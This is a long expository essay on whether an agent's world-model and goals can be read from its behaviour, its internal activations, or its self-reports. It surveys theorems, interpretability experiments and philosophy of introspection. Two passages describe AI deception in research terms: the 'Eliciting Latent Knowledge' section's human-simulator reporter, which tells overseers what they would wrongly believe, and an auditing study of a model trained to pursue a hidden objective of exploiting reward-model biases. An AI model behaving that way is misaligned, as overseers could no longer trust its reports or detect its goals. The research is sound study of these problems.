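Even a very capable agent can be ignorant of rare events. If parcels had less than about a 0.07 chance of arriving, a perfect agent would press blue at every k in the ten-parcel test, so the test couldn't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from no chance. Longer goals could, but at any finite depth some events are too unlikely to affect the agent's choices.

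Short-sighted agents need no world-model. A system that only has to pick the carrier most likely to deliver the next parcel must know which carrier is better, but it would make the same choice whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that when every goal concerns only the next step, even a perfect agent's choices cannot be used to narrow down any of the probabilities. At the extreme, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Longer goals reveal more because they let an experimenter make the agent choose between a goal that requires many successes of an action and one that requires many failures of the same action.

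The theorem's biggest limitation for our purposes is that it assumes the agent sees everything. People's goals mostly concern latent variables, which they cannot observe directly, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about these to be equally capable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in and that act partly at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent allowed to fail more often could toss a coin at every offer and reveal nothing about its world-model.

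The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, only the agent's first decision matters. After that it can act at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually make all the required attempts. It may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

This works only for goals about the hidden states themselves. Cifuentes points out that a perfect agent need not know the hidden probabilities if its goals concern only what it observes. For example, a system that reliably made the cousin well would have to encode how parcels affect the cousin's health, but one that reliably produced grateful letters would only have to encode how parcels affect letters. The woman's family would need some way of checking on the cousin to find out which kind of system they had.

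### Good directions from a bad map

A network trained to predict what comes next may do so almost perfectly without an accurate world-model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They took pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi records, computed routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

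All three networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 96 to 99 per cent of their complete routes were valid. The first network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads specific information from a network's activations, and it identified the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

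Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why making legal moves is weak evidence of a world-model. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board. Vafa and colleagues prove that a program that identified exactly the legal moves in every position would have recovered the rules completely. Near-perfect accuracy does not guarantee this, because two different positions can allow the same moves for a long time before their legal moves differ.

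Two further tests therefore covered longer continuations of a route. The first checked whether the networks allowed the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The true map would score 1. The two networks trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The second test checked whether the networks could tell different situations apart by the continuations each allows. The networks trained on shortest routes found only 20 and 24 per cent of the continuations that distinguish the situations, while the one trained on random walks found practically all of them.

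Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. They tested whether a few errors could explain this by adding errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The faults in the maps left the first network poor at handling detours. When the experimenters replaced 1 per cent of turns with random legal detours, its proportion of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and with 10 per cent detours it fell below 10 per cent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when three quarters of its turns were detours. Its training data had included many turns that no efficient route would. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a network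 trained on artificially generated games passed the new tests and one trained on championship games failed them, though the older tests had shown little difference between the two. These results fit the theorem, which guarantees a good model only in agents that succeed at many different things.

Language models had the same weakness at the time. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues settled the answer, but scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether it treated two sets of clues with the same implications alike. The far more capable models released since then may do better.

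### Accurate orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets from geometric patterns, such as their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's laws. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

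Many different models of the world could produce such predictions, so Vafa and colleagues gave the network new tasks with very little data to see how it would extrapolate. A physicist who knew Newton's laws would extrapolate from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each from a different simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on each one. The network often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones.

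The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the program was given predictions from a comparison model with access to the true masses and positions, it found the correct law every time.

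In the main simulation, a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its path, so the network had little chance to learn about that mass, which could make the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the distance to vary along the orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it did no better. The network may still hold the right information in a form that fine-tuning on a small dataset fails to use. Because the method requires researchers to name a candidate model in advance, they can conclude that the network does not extrapolate according to Newton's laws, but not what it does instead.

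A network trained to play legal moves in Othello was then fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. It often produced a board that was wrong but had the same legal next moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned just enough about the board to find the legal moves, which was all its original training required.

It is less clear why the transformer failed to learn gravity, which is the main question of *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). A network can learn the law from orbits if it starts with the right assumptions. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pablo Lemos and others, who built Newton's laws of motion into a different kind of network, trained it on orbital data, and recovered the law of gravity from it.

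## What brains, weights and activations show

One could try to find out what an agent believes or wants by looking inside it instead of at its behaviour. Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, but anyone who has a neural network's weights, which are a file of numbers, can easily record every activation as the network runs and change any of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what would be left to explain if scientists had this kind of access to brains. They note that many philosophers and scientists have argued that we would still be far from understanding thought.

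### A chip that engineers already understand

One way to test this claim is to study a system that people already understand, using only the methods they would use on a brain. Jonas and Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know exactly how the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the numbers held in small stores called registers, often by sending them through an arithmetic circuit. Jonas and Kording had a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. The "behaviours" they studied were the start-up sequences of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

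Neurologists learn what parts of the brain do from the effects of injuries, so Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked which of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when disabled. Each transistor does a small part of a simple operation such as addition, and one game may need that part during start-up when the others do not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

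Neuroscientists also look for things in the world that a neuron's firing rate varies with. On the chip, a few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they gave as examples was directly involved in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go, but when the chip ran the game Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

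The most successful method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but someone who discovered them would still not know that the chip carries out a list of instructions.

Brains differ from microprocessors, and Jonas and Kording accept that they used the methods naively. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. The chip also behaves the same way every time, and the researchers had complete data on it. They lacked a hypothesis about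 its structure, and they say that if someone could guess the right one, testing the guess would be reasonably easy. Much of the research on neural networks proceeds by guessing a structure and then testing for it.

### Reading information out of a network

The simplest guess is that a network carries a particular piece of information in a particular place. Suppose an AI system reads the cousin's letters for the woman who sends parcels, and her family wants to know whether it keeps track of the cousin's health. A researcher could run the system on thousands of letters from people whose health is known, record the activations at one layer, and label each recording "ill" or "well". The researcher would then train a probe to predict these labels from the activations, without changing the system's weights. If the probe predicts well on letters it wasn't trained on, the activations at that layer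 carry information about the writer's health.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and classifies the writer as ill if the total passes a threshold. A more complex probe can find information that the network stores in a more complicated form, but it can also compute part of the answer itself. If the activations record only the words of the letter, a powerful enough probe could still work out from those words that the writer is ill. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be. Some measure how much a probe can memorise, and others weigh its accuracy against its complexity.

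A linear probe's perfect score does not show that the network uses the information. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron has no outgoing connections, and its activation is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, but the model would behave exactly as it did before on every input.

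Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by changing it and observing the effect on the network's output. The best-known example comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a network only on lists of moves, then used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. Their method needed nonlinear probes. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes were enough if the labels described each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Li and colleagues had missed this simpler encoding because they labelled the discs as black or white.

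The probe results do not contradict the wrong boards that Vafa and colleagues got from their fine-tuned Othello network. A network may carry the full board in its activations, where a probe can read it, but readily use only part of it when fine-tuned on a new task.

### A map and a plan in a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for both a world-model and a plan inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model had to steer a marker through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. Each prompt contained the whole grid as text, with an A for the marker, a G for the goal and a # for each wall square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

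The model writes out reasoning before each move. Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before this reasoning began, and again after it finished. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, and trained it to predict what was on that square. They then ran the probe on every square to produce a map.

A linear probe labelled only 39 per cent of squares correctly, while a small neural network labelled around 70 per cent correctly, and 76 per cent at best, on the 11 × 11 grids. The network labelled the true goal square as the goal between 83 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it also gave that label to several of the surrounding squares. Its best single guess was less than two steps from the true goal on average. It was much worse at placing walls. After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell from 75 to 60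 per cent, perhaps because the activations then reflected the next move more than the layout.

Arghal and colleagues used the maps to investigate the model's mistakes. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97 per cent in the smallest grids to 79 per cent in the largest. A wrong move could mean that the model was not pursuing the goal, or that it was pursuing it with a wrong picture of the grid. Depending on the size of the grid, between 42 and 74 per cent of the wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor world-model rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

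This result would be impressive, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its mistakes. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Two of the four possible moves often bring the marker closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would look right by chance on a map with random errors, and the study does not estimate how many. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves no better than the real grid did. In the smallest grids, 90 per cent of moves were right on the decoded map, compared with 97 per cent on the real one. If the model believed and acted on the decoded map, we would expect more of its moves to be right on that map than on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by reducing each blurred goal to a single square.

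They then trained a larger decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from the same activations. The table shows how often the decoder got every move right up to a given point.

| Moves predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| First four moves | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| First five moves | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the next move easier to decode and the later ones harder. Beyond about eight moves, the decoder almost never got the whole sequence right. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because sensible routes rarely double back, so always guessing a straight line would probably beat it too. The decoder might also have worked out a route itself from the blurred map. To make this less likely, Arghal and colleagues had it predict all ten moves at once, so it could not build later moves on earlier ones.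 They leave to future work whether the map and the plan cause the model's moves.

Finding the goal square in a model's activations does not show that the model is trying to reach it, because the prompt marks the square with a G and a model could represent where the G is without having that goal. In one version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with goals, since collecting keys is common in games. A probe that located the key would not reveal whether the model was pursuing the key for its own sake or had misjudged what the key was for.

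### Several algorithms in one network

A probe looks for one variable at a time, whereas mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the whole algorithm that a neural network runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the field's standard tests single out one algorithm. They used networks small enough for them to check every candidate algorithm. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

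A network can compute XOR in many ways. It can compute whether at least one input is on and whether both are on, and output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Or it can compute whether only the left input is on and whether only the right input is on, and output 1 if either is true. The two methods always give the same answer, but only the first has a variable for "both are on". An observer has to find out which method the network uses to know whether it has that variable.

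Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies for finding out which algorithm a network uses. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when run on its own, and then interpret each neuron in it as a logical step. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that correspond to each step. To test a match, researchers set those neurons to the values they would have on a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way. Both passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

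Larger networks had even more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce it further. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

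One reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists don't need to decide which is right. Similarly, if several explanations of a network all predict its behaviour and let engineers control it, any of them will do. This reply works for an engineer but is less help to the woman's family, who want to know whether the system that reads the letters has a variable for the cousin's health or only one for how cheerful the letters sound. Two explanations can differ on this even if both fit everything the system has done so far.

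Méloux and colleagues accept the objection that these are toy networks, but answer that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in larger ones. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since in their experiments it didn't narrow the candidates to one, and it would be odd to reject a quite different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

### Any algorithm in any network

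The second strategy has a further weakness, which depends on where researchers allow themselves to look. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They run the network on two inputs and copy the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable from the second run into the first. They then convert the result back into activations and let the network finish. The map's score is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

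Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, one exists that perfectly matches any given algorithm for a task to any given network that performs the task. The proof's main assumptions are that every possible input produces different activations at every layer and that every output can be reached from every layer. A complex enough map can then identify both inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and pick activations that make the network give that answer. This means the map itself runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

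This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tested for checks the order in which the two names appear. They fitted flexible maps to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not do the task. The maps still scored 100 per cent, so by this test the untrained models used the algorithm.

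But the scores fell sharply when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data. A map that had captured a real procedure for tracking who gave what to whom should work for any names, so they suggest making generalisation to new cases part of the test. Geiger and colleagues reach a similar view from philosophy, where an older argument holds that almost any physical object runs almost any computation if the mapping is loose enough. Most philosophers responded by looking for limits on which mappings count. Geiger and colleagues think the best way to approach such limits is to ask how well an explanation predicts and generalises.

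Researchers can also restrict the maps to linear ones, which are too simple to run the algorithm themselves. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the scores of linear maps rose roughly with the model's ability to do the task. But this restriction is justified only if networks store information linearly, and the poor results of linear probes on the grids suggest that they sometimes do not.

Linear maps can also mislead, as *Parasite Features* shows with its extra neuron for gender. Suppose the model also has a direction in its activations that controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values producing "are". Two sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, both have the value −0.5, and the model correctly continues both with "is". A linear map can combine the gender neuron and the verb direction into one coordinate halfway between them. If a researcher replaces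 this coordinate in the man's sentence with the one from the woman's, the verb value rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "are". The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. The paper reports finding such spurious features in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention does not determine where in the network each variable is. Researchers have to specify that separately, by assigning each variable its own part of the network.

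### The vault and the diamond

Checking whether an explanation generalises requires knowing the right answers in the new cases, but sometimes nobody knows the answers in the cases that matter most. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described this problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the example of a vault that contains a diamond.

An AI system protects the vault by operating its locks and traps. It chooses its actions using a predictor, a network trained to predict what the vault's camera will show. To predict well, the predictor probably has to track where the diamond is. The owner sees only the video. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the owner will see nothing wrong, even though the predictor's activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The woman whose neighbour forges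 the letters is in the same position as the owner.

The owner wants a reporter, another network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" To train it, people watch videos and supply the answers when they are sure of them. The report contrasts two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and passes it on. A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

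| What happens | What the person answers | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts up a photograph | Yes (wrongly) | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer the first two kinds of case correctly, so adding more of those cases to the training data wouldn't separate them. They differ on the third kind, where the owner needs help. Adding cases of that kind would be harmful, because people would wrongly label them "yes" and training would penalise the translator for answering correctly.

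The owner could install more cameras, or give the people who supply the answers an AI assistant. These people would catch more thefts, but a human simulator could learn to predict their better-informed beliefs, and would still be wrong whenever a thief fooled them. The owner could also favour the simpler reporter. Whether this helps depends on the predictor's world-model. Translating is easy if the world-model has a single variable for the diamond. But if it tracks the positions of atoms, or things for which people have no concept, the translator has to find the diamond among them, and simulating a person might be simpler. This is Wentworth's problem of matching one agent's latent variables to another's. The Alignment Research Center wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, and found a counterexample to each one it considered.

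Another method uses no human answers. Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), searched a model's activations for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, since exactly one of them must be true. But a person who believes that the diamond is in the vault also disbelieves that it is not, so a human simulator passes this test too.

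The worst-case problem remains open. The Alignment Research Center has since worked on the more modest aim of noticing when a network produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. The owner would then learn that the usual explanation for seeing the diamond on the video did not apply, but not what had happened to the diamond. A reporter trained in the ordinary way might well turn out to be a translator rather than a human simulator, but its score on the questions people can answer is no evidence either way.

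### Decoders that answer in sentences

Researchers have since built something close to the reporter. In LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a second language model takes in activations from the model under study and learns to answer questions about them in ordinary language. Its training examples come from prompts whose contents the researchers know. They might instruct a model to talk like a pirate, record its activations on a later message, and train the decoder to answer that the model is playing a pirate. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained decoders on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. These oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when it was absent from the model's input text. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) mentions a further variant, in which the decoder learns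 to predict the output of other interpretability tools applied to a model.

A great advantage of a decoder over a probe is that nobody has to choose in advance which variable to look for. Researchers can ask the decoder what the model is trying to do. But a decoder is also the most powerful kind of probe, and it has its own knowledge of which things usually occur together. If the activations show only that a letter came from a hospital, the decoder may answer that the writer is ill because that is likely, whether or not the model under study had inferred it. The answer will be equally fluent in either case. The decoder's training also relies on questions that people can already answer, so the vault problem applies to it too.

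A decoder's answers go to the researcher, and as Geiping notes, the model being read has no access to them. The answers are therefore not introspection, even if the decoder began as a copy of that model.

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this for goals in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these biases from invented documents, one of which claimed that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. It then exploited some biases that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

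Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it. The three that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams used prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many recurring features that people can try to interpret.

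The audit is good evidence that people with access to a model's internals and training data can find an objective that is hard to discover from conversation. It is weaker evidence about what the activations alone would have revealed, because the successful teams could also search the documents the model had learned its objective from. Nobody has a comparable record for a person. The objective was also one that people could state in a sentence, since people had invented it. If a system developed its own goal, that goal might concern latent variables its auditors had no words for, and they would have to recognise it without knowing what to look for.

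## How people know what they want, and how accurately

Learning a person's goals usually requires asking them. If her family asks the woman who sends parcels whether she wants her cousin to be well, she has to report a desire. If they ask why she sends the parcels, she has to say what causes her behaviour, which may be harder. She could be right that she wants her cousin to be well but wrong that this is why she still goes to the post office every month.

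Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people arrive at answers about what they want. Some think people monitor their own mental states, and others think people interpret themselves much as they interpret anyone else. A third group thinks people answer questions about their own minds by thinking about the world.

### Monitoring one's own mind

John Locke thought that people learn about their own minds through something very like a sense. In the twentieth century David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process", which takes a person's mental states as input and produces beliefs about them. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people scan only their own minds because of how they happen to be wired. If somebody connected a woman's scanner to her neighbour's brain, she could know that he meant to steal a parcel without inferring it.

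Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose a very simple version of this process. They describe the mind as having a "Belief Box" and a "Desire Box", which are labels for groups of states that play a certain role, not places in the brain. If the woman wants her cousin to be well, her Desire Box contains a representation of the cousin being well. A Monitoring Mechanism copies this representation, puts the copy into the frame "I desire that ___", and places the result in her Belief Box. She now believes that she wants her cousin to be well. The mechanism handles beliefs in the same way, so the account extends easily from belief to desire.

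The main evidence that people have some kind of monitoring of their own thoughts is that they can report them while giving almost no outward sign of them. Nichols and Stich cite experiments in which people thought aloud while multiplying 36 by 24, and researchers checked their reports against the steps the calculation requires. In another experiment, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They then reported which letters they had run through in their heads, and those who reported more letters had taken longer to answer.

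Sydney Shoemaker argued that if introspection worked like a sense, a rational person could lack it, as a blind person lacks sight. Such a person might watch himself take an aspirin without realizing he was in pain. Shoemaker thought this was impossible for a rational person. Amy Kind replied that even if all rational people can know their own minds, they may do so by monitoring them.

A more practical difficulty is that the mechanism can copy only what is already in the Desire Box. If the woman, like Wentworth's agent, has never had to compute a certain preference, the box may contain nothing about it. Desires also consist partly of tendencies to act and feel in certain ways, and it is unclear how such a mechanism could detect a tendency that the person is not currently showing.

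### Interpreting oneself

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would. For example, a woman might notice that she has sent her cousin a parcel every month for years and conclude that she must care about her cousin. Nichols and Stich think this cannot be the main way people know their minds. They recall an old joke in which one behaviourist greets another by saying "You're fine, how am I?", which is absurd because people can usually tell how they feel without an observer's help.

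Peter Carruthers thinks that people have a single "mindreading" system, which evolved for understanding others and which they later came to use on themselves. It combines sensory information with what the person knows about the situation to judge what someone thinks or wants. When people apply the system to themselves, the sensory information includes their inner speech and mental images, which nobody else can perceive. They therefore have better evidence about themselves than others do, but they still have to interpret it.

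In an example from Krista Lawlor, Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" come into her head. The words could express a real longing for another child or an idle daydream. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does want one. The account suits desires well, since people often seem to discover what they want in this way. It is less convincing for simple beliefs, such as that it is raining, which people can report without seeming to interpret anything.

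Richard Moran objects that someone who has to work out what she wants from clues is alienated from her own desires. That may be true of some people, and if so, it isn't an argument against the account. People can also misinterpret the clues, which is a more serious problem for anyone relying on self-reports. Katherine may enjoy imagining a newborn without wanting to bring up another child, and if her family expects her to want one, she may take her happiness as a sign that she does.

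### Thinking about the world instead

Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about how likely war is rather than examining your mind. You would do exactly the same if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency method because the person looks "through" the belief to what it is about.

Byrne states the method as a rule for moving from any claim p to "I believe that p". The conclusion will be true even when p is false, because somebody can reason from p only if they already believe p. A man who thinks that the Earth is flat can use the rule to conclude, correctly, that he believes it is flat. The rule works even though it looks like a bad inference, since the fact that it is snowing is hardly evidence that a particular person believes it.

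The method shows what a person believes after considering the question, which may not be what they believed before. Thinking about geopolitics may produce a new belief about war instead of revealing an old one. Moran, who also defends transparency, is less troubled by this because he thinks people make up their own minds about what to believe. In his view, the woman can answer a question about her belief by weighing the reasons for it, because she is entitled to assume that her reasons shape what she believes.

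It is much less clear that the method works for desire. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, notes that Evans may not have thought it worked for anything except belief. People often want something to be true when they know it is false, so they cannot find out what they want by asking what is true. In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Byrne and Boyle debate how far the method extends. Byrne argues that it covers mental states in general, and proposes that people find out whether they want something by asking whether it would be desirable. The woman considers whether it would be good for her cousin to be well, judges that it would, and concludes that she wants it.

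This method works only if people generally want what they judge to be desirable. Byrne describes lying miserably on a sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up but not wanting to go. He says he would not use the method here, because he already knows he intends to stay where he is. Roche's *Introspection, transparency, and desire* (2023) adds the case of Sinclair, who has decided he urgently needs to stop smoking. He keeps checking his watch before his break, glances at a colleague's purse that he knows contains cigarettes, and cannot stop picturing one. If he asked himself whether a cigarette would be desirable all things considered, he would conclude that he did not want one.

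Roche suggests that Sinclair may have an urge and not a desire. If this is wrong, Sinclair can still learn that he wants a cigarette by interpreting his behaviour and mental images, and can let that evidence override the transparency method. Roche thinks that what people want rarely conflicts with what they think desirable, because the same interests usually shape both, but he admits that he has not proved this. Such conflicts matter a great deal for predicting what a person will do. The man who keeps throwing away his cigarettes and buying more might sincerely say that he does not want to smoke, but he would be describing his values and not what he is likely to do.

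The three accounts can be combined, since people may use different methods for different mental states. They differ in the case where the woman sends parcels only out of habit. A working Monitoring Mechanism would no longer detect the desire, and she would say it had gone. If she interpreted her own behaviour, she might conclude from the parcels that she still cared. If she used the transparency method, she would judge that it would be good for her cousin to be well and report a desire that no longer moved her.

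Her report could also become true after she made it. Victoria McGeer argues that when people say what they want, they commit themselves to acting accordingly, and can then make their own predictions come true. If the woman told her family that she cared about her cousin, she might start taking more trouble over the parcels, which would make her report faithful but not grounded.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

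Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher-order cognitive processes. They reviewed experiments in which people did not notice something that affected their response, did not notice the response itself, or noticed both without realizing that the first had affected the second.

In their best-known experiment, they asked passers-by in a shop to evaluate four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. People instead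 gave reasons such as the quality of the stockings.

In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took a placebo pill before receiving electric shocks. The experimenters told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach. These people tolerated stronger shocks, presumably because they blamed the pill for what the shocks made them feel. Most of them denied that the information about the pill had made any difference.

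Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's explanations of their own behaviour came from common-sense theories and were often correct, but that a stranger with the same theories could do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in 1977 by asking students to judge a job applicant from a file. They varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee in an interview, and asked the students how much each detail had affected their judgements. The students were mostly wrong about this, except when judging her intelligence, and their answers closely matched the guesses of observers who had not read the file.

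Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that such experiments often ask participants for something they could not know. Each student read only one version of the file, while the experimenters measured a detail's effect by comparing the average judgements of different groups. A student could have known exactly how she weighed the spilled coffee without knowing how it affected the average. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), argue that people in the stocking experiment probably inspected the pairs from left to right and may have settled on the last when it seemed as good as the others. Position would then have mattered only by determining which pair they saw last, and they would have been right to deny choosing the pair for being on the right. Researchers have also reported preferences for the middle item, as Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani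 note in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, so the effect may depend on the setting.

Even if the results are sound, they concern people's explanations, not their desires. The shoppers knew which stockings they preferred. Nichols and Stich argue that the mechanism that detects a desire does not identify the desire's causes or effects. To identify those, people need the same psychological theories they use to explain others, and they make the same mistakes. In 2002 Wilson accepted a related limit on the argument, writing that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious, and that he and Nisbett had been wrong about such cases.

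### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

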